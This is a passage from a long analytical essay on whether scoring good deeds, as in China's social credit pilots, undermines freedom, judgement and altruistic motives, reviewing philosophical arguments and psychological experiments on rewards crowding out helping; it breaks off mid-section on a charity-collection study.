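The national rules have become stricter since then. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*. Under these rules, any measure that reduces someone's rights needs a basis in law or regulation. Local governments may still evaluate individuals to help decide whom to reward, but may not use private information or information unrelated to credit. Read literally, this last limit might rule out points for kindness altogether, since visiting a neighbour has little to do with creditworthiness.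 But MERICS had found no clear definition of "credit" in the thousands of documents that govern the system, so a keen local official may still have room to award them.

A national law was supposed to settle such questions, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed the bill as not enacted. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes the next large plan, which is about companies. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* summarises a study by the legal scholar Lin Jianxing, who finds a patchwork of separate systems, with only a limited number of cities rating how residents behave.

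### Vague honours and public approval

Meritown attached exact numbers to good conduct, whereas Beijing's rewards were vague. In *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected nearly 200,000 records from the city's social credit website, which published a blacklist and a "Redlist" of people and companies that deserved praise. The Redlist had three categories for individuals: taxi drivers, tour guides and "Five-Star Volunteers". The volunteers had each given between 1,500 and 25,400 hours, the higher figure being about twelve years of full-time work. Every blacklist entry gave a reason, but no Redlist entry explained why the person had received the honour.

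Engelmann and colleagues also read official stories about model citizens closely, and found that the heroes refused every material reward they were offered. They suggest that the vagueness about rewards may be deliberate, because people who knew exactly what honesty earned might come to treat it as a transaction. If so, the stories' writers agreed with the critics of scoring about what makes a good deed admirable. There are also more practical explanations. Officials may have filled the blacklists from existing legal records, which already included reasons, and there may not have been enough rewards to invite everyone to earn them.

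Many Chinese people seem to like the idea of social credit. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed more than 2,200 internet users in 2018 and reported the results in *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control*, an article for the German political foundation FES. Eighty per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Three quarters thought that Chinese society had a problem with trust. Knight (2025) explains the source of that worry in *Trust is good, control is better*, a history of the system. In 2008 alone, contaminated infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital, and a lawsuit against a Good Samaritan caused a public outcry. People who have seen a helper taken to court may find an official record of good deeds reassuring.

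The survey is still weak evidence that people approve of compulsory scoring. Engelmann and colleagues doubt how far anyone can trust an online survey in a country where the state watches the internet so closely. Most of Kostka's respondents also knew social credit as a voluntary app. More than 80 per cent used a commercial scheme such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit. Only 7 per cent said they belonged to a government pilot, although 43 per cent lived in a place that had one. City dwellers and richer people, who can get more of the benefits, were the most enthusiastic. People can also approve of a system and fear it. In a Chinese newspaper's survey that MERICS cites, 83.9 per cent were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing.

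Even sincere approval from four people in five wouldn't answer the fifth, if that person has no way to leave.

### When a gift becomes a requirement

Public servants in Meritown must earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and since 2020 volunteering has been the only way to earn them. Before the rule, a clerk who spent her Sundays at an old people's home was doing more than anyone could ask of her. Now she is also meeting a condition for promotion, and her manager can ask why she missed a week.

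Philosophers call a deed supererogatory when it is good to do and not wrong to leave undone. J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958) made the idea central to modern ethics with the case of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. If he had stayed where he was, nobody could have told him that he ought to have jumped. Urmson thought that people may demand basic duties from one another much as they demand payment of a debt, but that demanding heroism in this way would be appalling. He also thought it better for people to choose the finer course freely than under pressure, even moral pressure.

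Visiting a neighbour is a far smaller sacrifice than jumping on a grenade, but it can also be more than duty requires. Suppose the woman's town stops awarding five points for a visit and instead deducts five from every able-bodied resident who goes a week without making one. She sets off on Saturday with the same shopping list, but she can no longer make the visit as a gift, because the town already expects it of her and will deduct points if she stays at home.

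The penalty alone doesn't make visiting a moral duty. If a council fined people for not whistling, they still wouldn't be morally obliged to whistle. But a council may have the authority to share out the care of housebound people, just as it can tax. If so, the weekly visit becomes part of what she owes, and only the extra hours she stays go beyond her duty. Either way, she can do fewer good things unasked.

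That isn't always a loss, because some help was owed all along and a rule may just make people provide it. French law punishes those who could safely help a person in danger and don't, and it would be strange to complain that this deprives rescuers of something. If the old man would otherwise go hungry, he arguably had a claim on the whole town, and for three years one generous woman met it on everyone's behalf. Compulsion would spread the burden more fairly. The objection is much stronger when a scheme penalises people for not giving what no one had a claim to, such as an afternoon's company or a second visit that week.

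Researchers have tested whether students who are required to volunteer become less willing to do so later. The objection that compulsory scoring takes away freedom and judgement is separate, and would stand even if the students became more willing.

### The freedom to fall

Philosophers had a related argument about drugs and brain interventions that might make people behave better. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the bioethicist John Harris objected to interventions that would make wrongdoing impossible. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made Adam "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris held that someone who cannot do wrong isn't choosing to do right, and so can't be virtuous in doing it.

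Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu replied in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). They imagined a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide on a grave wrong, such as murder, the machine changes that person's mind without their noticing. It leaves minor lies and petty cheating alone. Persson and Savulescu argue that people who would never have decided to murder anyone are as free as before, because the machine never intervenes in their decisions. Would-be murderers do lose some freedom, but Persson and Savulescu think saving the victims would be worth that loss, since freedom is not the only thing that matters.

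Their reply seems right about murder but is less helpful to a town with a points table, partly because the cases differ in how much freedom people lose. Harris's argument doesn't apply directly to penalties, which leave people able to do wrong and accept the penalty. A Meritown clerk can spend every Sunday in bed if she gives up on promotion. She is still free to fall, and if she volunteers because she cares about the residents of the home, Harris's argument doesn't show that her choice lacks virtue. A critic of scoring has to make the more modest claim that a choice becomes less free as the penalty for refusing grows.

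The benefits differ too, because the machine steps in only to prevent terrible harm, whereas Meritown deducts points from officials who play cards at work. By Persson and Savulescu's reasoning, a council should consider whether the harm prevented is worth the freedom lost. Most of Meritown's table would probably fail that test, though preventing hunger might pass. But the council could also raise taxes and pay someone to deliver the old man's meals. That would cost residents a little money and leave them free to decide how to spend their Saturdays, so the council would need to explain why it preferred to compel people to visit him.

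Unlike the God Machine, a scoring system also affects people who would have done the right thing anyway, because the office can't tell who needs pressure until it has recorded what everyone does. The woman has to report her visits, hope that the office enters them correctly, and find out in January whether the rules have changed. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On his view the woman has lost some freedom, although she has never lost a point. How much she has lost depends on the checks on the office's power. Meritown lets residents appeal against their scores online, which is a check on clerical mistakes, but officials there could add new offences quickly.

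This means the freedom argument holds up unusually well in the equal-deeds comparison, even when motives are equal too. The residents of the penalised town still can't stay at home without being penalised. That won't persuade someone who thinks that only the benefits of deeds matter, but most people think that having a real choice about such things is part of a good life. If they are right, the residents have suffered a distinct harm, though a small one for anyone who never wanted to refuse.

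### Offers and threats

Much then depends on whether a scheme threatens people or makes them an offer. Under the usual test, from Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person worse off than if nobody had proposed anything, and an offer if accepting it leaves them better off. The town that lowers heating bills for visitors is making an offer. If it raises the standard tariff and lets people earn the old price back, it is making a threat, even though the leaflet about the scheme might look the same.

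The test needs a baseline, and people can disagree about which one to use. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone is entitled to be treated. Heating raises a milder form of the same problem. If bills in the woman's town have always been so high that pensioners shiver, a discount for visitors leaves them better off than before. But if residents are entitled to a warm home, the council is withholding something it owes them until they do it a favour.

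Meritown used both offers and threats. The discount for residents rated AAA was an offer, at least if the standard price stayed the same, and police monitoring of those rated D was a threat. Since everyone began with 1,000 points and the table listed more than twice as many penalties as rewards, residents probably saw the system mostly as something that could hurt them.

Reward-only schemes can also become harder to refuse over time. Sixth Tone's *'Moral Bank' Rewards Upright Citizens* quotes a Sesame Credit user whose high score let her rent a home without a deposit. One landlord who waives deposits for high scorers is making an offer. If every landlord in the city did it, only tenants without a score would still have to pay a deposit. They would pay no more than before, so by Nozick's test nobody would have threatened them, but staying out of the scheme would now put them at a disadvantage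 in competing for flats.

Ruth Grant argues that every incentive is an exercise of power and not just a trade between willing parties. If she is right, an offer can be objectionable even when someone willingly accepts it. In plea bargaining, one of her examples, a prosecutor offers a lighter sentence to a defendant who gives up the right to a trial. Even an innocent defendant may rationally accept, but that doesn't settle whether the prosecutor should have had the power to make the offer.

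Grant's tests of purpose, voluntariness and effect on character give different results for different items in the same scoring table. Points for visiting the housebound serve a purpose that residents would probably endorse. But a quarter of Meritown's most severe offences, which lower a resident's level at once, are political, and two thirds of those political offences involve petitioning the local government. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often dislike it. No discount would make penalising it a proper use of power, and a resident who volunteers to stay in good standing is supporting the same system that penalises her neighbour for complaining. This is a reason to judge a scheme by its whole table, since the items that reward kindness may make the rest look respectable.

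### Who decides what counts as kindness

The woman might not mind any of this if she is glad to visit, never wants to petition anyone, and finds the points rather encouraging. The other complaint is that even someone like her can lose something, because she may gradually come to rely on the table to decide what counts as kind.

*Value Capture* (2024), by the University of Utah philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how a simplified version of a person's values can take over her practical reasoning. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing in that direction, enters a setting that presents them in a simpler form, usually as numbers. For example, a man buys a step counter because he wants to be healthy, and within a few months he cares about steps instead. He may walk around the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps when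 sleep would be better for his health.

Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why official numbers are so simple. A number is useful to a large organisation because it means the same thing to people who know nothing about the circumstances. A council officer can compare 260 points with 180 without having met either resident. To allow that comparison, whoever wrote the rules had to leave out details that only someone on the spot would understand, and those details often determine whether an act is kind or interfering.

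Suppose the woman teaches her neighbour to order his groceries online. He is delighted, because he has hated depending on her, but she stops earning five points a week. On another Saturday he is low and wants to be left alone, so she leaves the bags on the step and misses the minimum time for a visit. She lets him buy her a coffee, although he can't easily afford it, because he is tired of always receiving help. She knows that he has begun to forget things, and tells his doctor but not the rest of the street. The scoring table doesn't cover any of this. A rule for the coffee would be absurd, and she couldn't claim points for her discretion without revealing what she had kept private.

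A better table could include some of these deeds. The council might pay a bonus when a resident becomes more independent. But then visitors would have a reason to press a frightened man to manage alone, and the council would need a further rule to stop them. Every addition also gives more of the judgement to the person who drafts the table.

Another problem with a common scale is that unlike acts cancel out. In Meritown, 300 hours of voluntary work earns 50 points and abusing a family member loses 50, so a man who did both would be back where he started. Even if nobody in Meritown believes that morality works this way, a resident who judges himself by his total may too easily feel that he has made up for what he did. A court, by contrast, would look at the intent and context of the abuse. The legal scholar Yongxi Chen makes a broader objection of this kind to China's social credit system,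 arguing that it relies on an idea of trustworthiness with the context removed and that authorising it by law would not repair the damage to people's autonomy.

One way to keep context is to let people who know the residents do the scoring. In Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province, a state-backed "moral bank" has lent to 1,747 households based on their character. Sixth Tone reports that ten villagers investigate each applicant, ask people who know them well, and work out a score. One of the four things they check is how the applicant gets on with the neighbours. These villagers might well find out about the coffee. But because the score depends on their opinions instead of a crude rule, they might also mark down a woman who left a violent husband, or anyone the village dislikes.

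Exact scoring rules invite people to follow the table instead of their own judgement, while loose rules give more discretion to whoever applies them. SCCEI notes that many of Meritown's items were also vague, which gave local officials flexibility and raised doubts about bias. Beijing's unexplained honours may have kept volunteers from counting hours towards a prize, but they left nobody a standard for disputing the choice of winners.

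Defenders of scoring can answer that most people's values are less rich and subtle than Nguyen supposes. The man who had never helped anyone until the points came in may have had no conception of kindness for the points table to simplify. For him, "visit a housebound person once a week" is useful advice, and he can learn about coffee and discretion later from the old man. People have always learned to be good from rules of thumb. These rules do little harm if people outgrow them, though a person has less reason to outgrow a rule when their heating bill depends on it.

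Value capture is also a claim about psychology, and people can use a score without believing in it. Liu's fieldwork gives some reason to think that many do. In an outline of the talk *Metricocracy* (2025), he describes a system that was meant to give the state a clearer view of its citizens but produced opacity, distortion and disillusionment. Disillusioned people have presumably kept some standard of their own against which they judge the score. Engelmann and colleagues also cite a study of Chinese social media in which people mostly discussed how to game the commercial schemes for a higher score. These people could have come to value the score itself, which is the problem Nguyen describes, or they could have thought it silly and wanted only the discounts.

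### What remains if people can leave

Suppose the council gives way, restores the old tariff, abolishes the penalties and keeps the totals private. Residents who like the scheme can sign up, and it no longer applies to the others. Rongcheng did something similar in 2021.

Most of the complaint about freedom then disappears. The woman can stay at home on Saturday without being penalised, and her visits again go beyond what anyone demands of her. Grant's concern about power is weaker but remains, because the council still uses public money to steer people, and a discount is harder to refuse for someone who can't afford to heat her house. But the council can address this by helping poor households with their bills whether or not they visit anyone.

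The complaint about judgement hardly changes when scoring is voluntary. Nobody forces people to wear step counters, and Nguyen's examples are mostly of people who took up a measure willingly. Volunteers may even be more at risk, because they aren't on guard against the score as people who resent it are. A right to leave helps only those who notice that their idea of kindness has narrowed, and value capture makes this harder to notice because people are by then judging themselves by their points.

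Nguyen's *The Score* (2026) gives a reason not to condemn all scoring. Nguyen asks why scores are so enjoyable in games and so deadening in institutions. A player takes up an arbitrary aim for an evening, cares about it intensely and drops it when the game ends. The points don't affect the rest of her life, and if she is bored she can play something else. A town could hold a contest on similar terms. Neighbours who competed for one weekend to deliver the most soup, with a wooden spoon as the prize, would probably enjoy it and go back to normal on Monday. They could not put aside a permanent score linked to their heating bills so easily.

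In the equal-deeds comparison, the complaint about judgement is harder to pin down than the complaint about freedom. If the woman adopted the council's table completely, she would stop doing the kind acts it omits, and the deeds in the two towns would no longer be equal. To keep them equal, we have to imagine a table that always picks what she would have chosen herself. She would then do everything right but have no part in working out what was right. Some people would see that as a serious loss. Others would point out that many good people have followed the rules of a religion all their lives without working them out. Nguyen would probably answer that a tradition can leave room for a person to interpret it in her own circumstances, whereas a points table has to suit the office that adds up the points.

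An opt-out also can't protect people from a table that others use. If the council starts to plan its services around recorded visits, it may see that the old man has had a caller every week and conclude that he is well looked after. The council has no record of visits by the woman who declined to register, so it may send someone else to see him for ten minutes on a Saturday morning, when she usually comes.

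## Evidence on whether rewards weaken the motive to help

Atiq's argument that people are worse off without good motives applies to the woman with the housebound neighbour only if points would weaken her concern for him. Psychologists have run experiments on similar questions since 1971. Most tested whether rewards reduce people's enjoyment of puzzles or drawing. A smaller number tested helping, sharing or giving, and these are more relevant to her case.

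### How to measure a motive

Researchers can't observe a motive directly, so they look at what people do after a reward ends. They leave people free to do something else and compare them with people who were never rewarded. They also ask people how interested they are or what they intend to do in future.

Observing whether people keep helping after a reward ends can be misleading, and so can asking them why they help. People may help less because they are annoyed at losing the reward or now think of helping as a job that somebody ought to pay for. Others may keep helping out of habit. People's accounts of their own motives may be flattering, as with Titmuss's donors, or mistaken, because people don't always know why they act.

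Gold describes a better method, used by the psychologist Daniel Batson, which is to remove the selfish reasons for helping and see who still helps. Batson found that people who feel strong empathy for someone in need still tend to help. A similar test for the woman would be to have a nurse take over the old man's shopping and do it well. She should be relieved if she wants him to eat, but disappointed if she wants the five points a week she has lost. None of the experiments below combines withdrawing a reward with a test like this. They can show that people help less, but the researchers have to infer why.

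### Why a reward might weaken a motive

Deci and Ryan attribute crowding out to people feeling controlled. Gold notes a difficulty with this explanation, raised by the psychologist Adam Grant. People do puzzles for fun, but they often have to push themselves to help someone. If the woman drags herself out on a wet Saturday because the old man needs bread, she may not feel very free to begin with, so the points would have little effect on that feeling. Deci and Ryan accept that people feel freer when they identify with the values they act on, so their explanation may still fit her.

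The idea that the woman may infer her motive from the points comes from Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own motives partly from their circumstances.

Gold's explanation depends on framing, meaning the concepts a person uses to think about a situation. Some of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. Two thirds of players cooperated when experimenters called it the "Community Game", compared with one third when they called it the "Wall Street Game".

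In another version, each player can either give the other 12 or take 6 for themselves. If both give, each gets 12, and if both take, each gets 6. If only one gives, the taker gets 18 and the giver gets nothing. More people cooperate when they see the choice described this way than when they see the same payoffs in a grid, and many of them describe giving as "helpful" or "generous". The description brings different reasons to mind. Gold argues that a reward does too, and that it is likely to displace other reasons because people tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances.

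If Deci and Ryan or Bem are right, the woman's concern may have weakened. If Gold is right, it may be as strong as ever but no longer on her mind on Saturday mornings, and hearing that the old man had been ill might be enough to remind her of it. That would be a much smaller loss, at least until the neglected concern began to fade, as Atiq predicts.

The evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations. Gold cites an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross in which a conspicuous reward weakened motivation more than the same reward did when people barely noticed it. This fits the framing account, but it also fits Bem's, because people can't draw conclusions about themselves from a reward they hardly noticed.

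### Puzzles and drawings

In Deci's 1971 experiment, 24 students worked on puzzles over three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During a break in each session, he left each student alone with the puzzles and some magazines, and timed how long they kept working on the puzzles. After the pay stopped, the paid students spent less time on the puzzles than they had in the first session, while the unpaid students spent slightly more. Gold reports that the paid students also expressed less interest in the task. The sample was too small to establish very much, but the design was simple, and other researchers soon adapted it.

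Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, when no reward was offered, the children who had drawn for the promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 17 or 18 per cent in the other two groups. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, note that researchers have repeated this result with other tasks and rewards.

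The surprise certificates did not weaken the motive to draw, so the harm came from drawing in order to get a certificate. If the same is true of helping, the town could surprise the woman with a gift after three years without weakening her motive to help. Points that the town advertises in advance are more like the promised certificate.

### The dispute over the average effect

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Rewards for doing a task at all reduced how much people later chose to do it by 0.40 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.36 when the reward was for completing the task and 0.28 when it was for doing the task well.

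An effect of 0.40 is moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had been rewarded would later do less of the task than about two thirds of those who had not. The town's points most resemble a reward for doing the task at all, because the woman gets five whether she stays for ten minutes or all afternoon.

The effects on the interest people reported were less than half as large, at 0.15 for rewards given for doing a task and 0.17 for rewards given for completing it. People may lose interest without noticing, or they may still like the puzzles but have started to think of them as work, in which case free-choice activity exaggerates their loss of interest. Positive feedback, such as praise, increased people's motivation.

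Other psychologists disputed the overall finding. Judy Cameron and David Pierce had published a meta-analysis in 1994 that found only limited harm, which they thought teachers and employers could easily prevent. Robert Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron replied to the 1999 study, arguing that rewards could have negative, neutral or positive effects. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. That year, Cameron, Banko and Pierce published a new analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, and called such effects a myth in its subtitle.

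Much of the dispute was about which cases to emphasise. Cameron and her colleagues found that rewards for dull tasks made people more willing to do them later. But they also found harm when the task was interesting and people expected a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did it. Both sides accept that rewards can do damage in roughly the conditions that Lepper and his colleagues created. They disagree about how much this matters in schools and workplaces, where many tasks are dull and rewards can depend on good work.

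### Enjoying a task and caring about a person

Experiments on puzzles don't measure the woman's motive for buying her neighbour's groceries, however one classifies it. She may find the shopping as dull as any task in these experiments, but she does it because her neighbour has to eat. Deci and Ryan count helping other people as extrinsically motivated, because its goal lies outside the activity. Gold objects that people can want an outside goal for its own sake, as the woman surely does.

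Findings about puzzles may not be a good guide to how rewards affect the motive to help. Someone who has stopped enjoying a puzzle has no reason to finish it, but if a woman earns points for bringing an old man food, he still needs food after the points stop. His need could revive her concern, so it might survive a reward better than an interest in puzzles does. On the other hand, people may value help partly because it is given freely, and hardly anyone values solving puzzles for that reason, so a reward could damage the motive to help more.

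*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a larger review, combined 183 samples with more than 212,000 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people had incentives, though it mattered less when the incentives depended directly on performance. But someone who no longer cares about a neighbour can still deliver their groceries well, so this review, which measured performance, also leaves open whether rewards weaken the motive to help.

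### Toys for toddlers who help

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested helping directly. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or another object and tried but failed to reach it. When toddlers picked it up, she gave some a cube that would make a toy jingle, praised others, and took the object from the rest without a word.

After a child had helped five times, the cubes and praise stopped. The child then had nine more chances to help, but had to leave an attractive musical toy to do so. Toddlers who had received cubes helped in 53 per cent of these trials, compared with 81 per cent for those who had received praise and 89 per cent for those who had received neither.

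In Behavioral Scientist's *Infans economicus*, the economist Samuel Bowles describes this as a 40 per cent fall in helping after the children got a toy. 53 is about 40 per cent less than 89, but the two figures come from different children. Each group had only 12 children, and ten of the 12 who had received cubes still helped at least once.

The experiment shows that the effect doesn't require sophisticated reasoning, because 20-month-olds are unlikely to examine their own motives. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a child who gets a reward may come to see helping as a way to get something better. They also point out that the result applies to children who were already keen to help, since they tested only those who had helped five times. They accept that rewards might encourage shy or reluctant children. The woman is like the toddlers in the experiment, while the man who had never helped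 anyone is more like the children they left out.

### Whether the children were paying the adult back

The toddlers may have helped less because they were cross that the adult had stopped giving them cubes. They might have been treating her as she had treated them, in which case their general willingness to help may have been unaffected.

Ulber and colleagues tested whether rewards weaken the motive to share in 96 three-year-olds. Each child worked with a puppet to get marbles out of a machine, which gave three to the child and one to the puppet. If the child gave the puppet a marble, the child received a small gift, praise or a neutral response. In the first study, the puppet gave the gifts and then announced that it wouldn't give any more, though the gift box was obviously still full. In the second study, an adult gave the gifts and then left the room, so the child had no reason to be angry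 with the puppet.

Across both studies, children who had received gifts later shared fewer marbles than the others. The difference was not quite statistically significant in the second study alone, but the two studies' results did not differ reliably. So resentment may explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

The effect also spread to situations in which nobody had rewarded the children. When an adult handed out dice unequally, the children who had received gifts for sharing marbles were less likely to share the dice. In the last task, an adult gave each child six stickers and the puppet none. Children who had got gifts from the puppet shared fewer stickers than the others. Those who had got gifts from the adult shared about as many, but only after more prompting. This is some support for Frey's worry about motivational spillover, though each session lasted only about 25 minutes.

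### A replication that found no effect

In an undergraduate thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, using toy banknotes as the reward. All 18 children who had received banknotes helped every time in the nine unrewarded trials that followed, as did nearly all the children in the other groups.

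With scores this close to perfect, a slight weakening of motive would have been undetectable, but it would have been obvious if the banknotes had cut helping to anything like 53 per cent. The children may have been old enough to have learned that they ought to help, or toy money may have been a poor reward. An assistant also stayed in the room, which could have made the children more obedient. The original effect may also have been partly luck, which is always a danger with groups of 12 children.

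Another study that Zapata Ramírez describes suggests that the effect of rewards depends on upbringing. In 1989, Richard Fabes and his colleagues asked schoolchildren to sort coloured paper to help sick children in a hospital. Children who had received a reward did less sorting in a later free period if their mothers approved of using rewards, but the reward made little difference if their mothers disapproved.

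Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing Atiq's worry about children who grow up earning points for kindness. It suggests that regular rewards at home make children more dependent on them elsewhere. But the researchers did not decide how the mothers raised their children, so some mothers may have come to favour rewards because their children would do very little without them.

### Students who had to volunteer

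An enforced reward system might also damage people's motives by making them help whether they want to or not. Stukas, Snyder and Clary (1999), in *The Effects of "Mandatory Volunteerism" on Intentions to Volunteer*, studied students who had to volunteer in order to graduate, much as Meritown's public servants have to volunteer to stay eligible for promotion. Students with more volunteering experience generally intended to volunteer more in future. That link disappeared among students who felt strongly that someone else was controlling them.

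The researchers then required some students in an experiment to help and gave others a choice. Among students who had thought beforehand that they were unlikely to volunteer freely, those required to help reported weaker intentions to volunteer in future than those given a choice. The requirement made little difference among students who were already willing.

Critics of scoring usually fear the opposite, that schemes weaken the motive of people who already help. The result fits Deci and Ryan's account fairly well, because willing students would have helped anyway and may not have felt any pressure. It also counts against a council's hope that compulsion will make reluctant residents kind. But the students were reporting their intentions, and people can easily intend to volunteer without doing it.

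### Giving beyond the bonus

In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 adults in rural Senegal to decide how much real money to give to a local mosque, school or health facility. Everyone played two games. In one, they divided 1,200 francs, about half a day's farm wage, between themselves and the cause. In the other, they started with 1,000 francs and earned a bonus of 200 if they gave at least 200.

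The bonus stops growing at 200 francs, so someone who would give 500 without a bonus gets the same bonus whether she gives 200, 500 or 900. If she gives less than 500, she can't be doing it for a bigger bonus. A town could run a similar test by awarding points for only the first visit each week and counting how many people still made a second.

People who gave between 200 and 1,000 francs in the game without a bonus gave 441 on average. The same people gave 386 when there was a bonus, about 13 per cent less. Lancker and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the "warm glow", or satisfaction, that people got from each extra franc they gave.

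Another possible explanation is that people gave away about two fifths of whatever they had, and they had less at the start of the bonus game. Across everyone in the study, the average gift was 40 per cent of the maximum without the bonus and 41 per cent with it.

Lancker and colleagues answer that if the smaller starting sum were responsible, gifts should have fallen whichever game came first. Gifts fell by about 88 francs among people who had already played without a bonus, but not among people who played the bonus game first. This is a good reply, though the order of the games wasn't properly random. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin to decide it, but 69 per cent of participants played without the bonus first, so some interviewers probably skipped the toss. The results were similar for the five interviewers with the most even split between the two orders.

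If the order effect is real, a bonus does the most damage when it comes after people have already been giving freely, as the points did for the woman. Lancker and colleagues also infer that the damage mostly disappears when the bonus ends, because people who began with the bonus game gave about as much in both games. That inference is shakier, because these people would also have given about equally in both games if the bonus had lowered their giving and the effect had lasted into the next game.

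The biggest givers cut their gifts by the largest proportion, up to 37 per cent. Some of that may be chance, since anyone who gives unusually generously in one game is likely to give less in another. The study is also about the satisfaction of giving, which a person could lose while still caring about the people who use the clinic.

### Employers and workers in the laboratory

*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight laboratory experiments on gift exchange, in which one person plays an employer who offers a wage and another plays a worker who decides how much effort to make. Effort is costly to the worker, so a selfish worker would do as little as possible, but many workers repay a generous wage with extra effort.

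Contracts with explicit incentives reduced voluntary cooperation, and it stayed lower after the incentives ended. This happened even when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. *Performance Incentives and the Dynamics of Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kessler and Königstein, 2008) had already described a similar lasting effect.

Cooperation fell mainly because employers offered lower wages, which gave workers less generosity to return. At any given wage, the workers responded much as before, which suggests that the incentives had done little to weaken their wish to return a favour.

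Something similar could happen in the town. Before the scheme, the old man's daughter may have thanked the woman warmly and brought her a cake at Christmas. Once the town gives points for the visits, the daughter may feel that the points are thanks enough and stop offering her own. If the woman visits less after the points end, the reason may be the missing thanks, not a change in her readiness to be kind. An experiment that recorded only her visits would not show which it was.

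### How long the effects last

The experiments provide the least evidence on how long the effects last. The toddlers went straight from earning cubes to earning nothing, and the Senegalese participants played both games in one sitting. Lepper and his colleagues waited up to two weeks, which is long for this research, but they were studying drawing rather than helping. Field studies have followed people for longer after conservation payments ended, and Lancker and colleagues cite some that found lasting damage and one that found no effect after six years. Those studies mostly measure whether people keep conserving, so it is hard to tell from them why people continue or stop.

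The rewards were also brief. The toddlers earned five cubes, whereas the woman has collected points for a year and might continue for ten years. Long exposure could do more damage, as Atiq's account of habit would predict. But she might also stop noticing the points, and Ross's finding about conspicuous rewards suggests that they would then do less damage.

It seems reasonable for a town deciding what to do next year to expect that advertised points will weaken some willing helpers' motives, and that thanks and praise are safer. The best support comes from the experiments with children, which involve real helping and sharing, but they are small, and the replication in Medellín is a reason to doubt them. They can't be used to estimate how much an adult who has cared about someone for three years would change. To find out, researchers would have to introduce points in some towns and not others,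 wait several years, and then see which helpers were relieved when a nurse took over the shopping.

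## Evidence on whether rewards reduce the good that is done

The council can count how often the neighbour gets his groceries, whatever points do to the woman's concern for him. Titmuss predicted that paying for good deeds would lead to fewer of them. According to *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), Arrow and Solow assumed that a payment adds to whatever altruism already supplies. If they were right, a reward might waste money but couldn't reduce the number of good deeds. Three well-known studies from around the end of the 1990s suggest that it can.

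### Parents who came late

Brown's objections to Sandel's use of the Israeli day-care fines were about what the parents thought, not the figures. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks they only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, picked at random, announced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A parking fine at the time was 75 shekels. After 12 weeks the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

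Before the fine, parents at these six centres were late about 8 times a week per centre. The average rose to 16.4 during the fine and to 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how little they had to fear if they came late. This would also explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents still knew this. Lateness took a few weeks to reach its new level, which fits the explanation if parents were testing how the centre would react. If the explanation is right, parents need not have become any less considerate towards the teachers.

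The study concerns a penalty for a lapse, so it is more relevant to Meritown's deductions than to its points for kindness. If a town deducts five points for a missed visit, residents might also learn that nothing worse will happen.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described the same situation in an online survey and got the opposite result. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral concerns about lateness did not change in the way the original explanation would suggest. But respondents were only imagining the traffic and the waiting teacher, so the survey is weak evidence against a study of real parents, although that study included only six centres with fines, all in one part of one city.

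### Pupils who collected for charity

On a few days each year, Israeli secondary-school pupils go from door to door in pairs to collect money for a good cause. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, compared three groups of 30 pairs. All the pupils heard a talk about the importance of the collection and learned that the amount each pair raised would become public. The researchers offered no payment to one group, 1 per cent of what each pair collected to another, and 10 per cent to the third.

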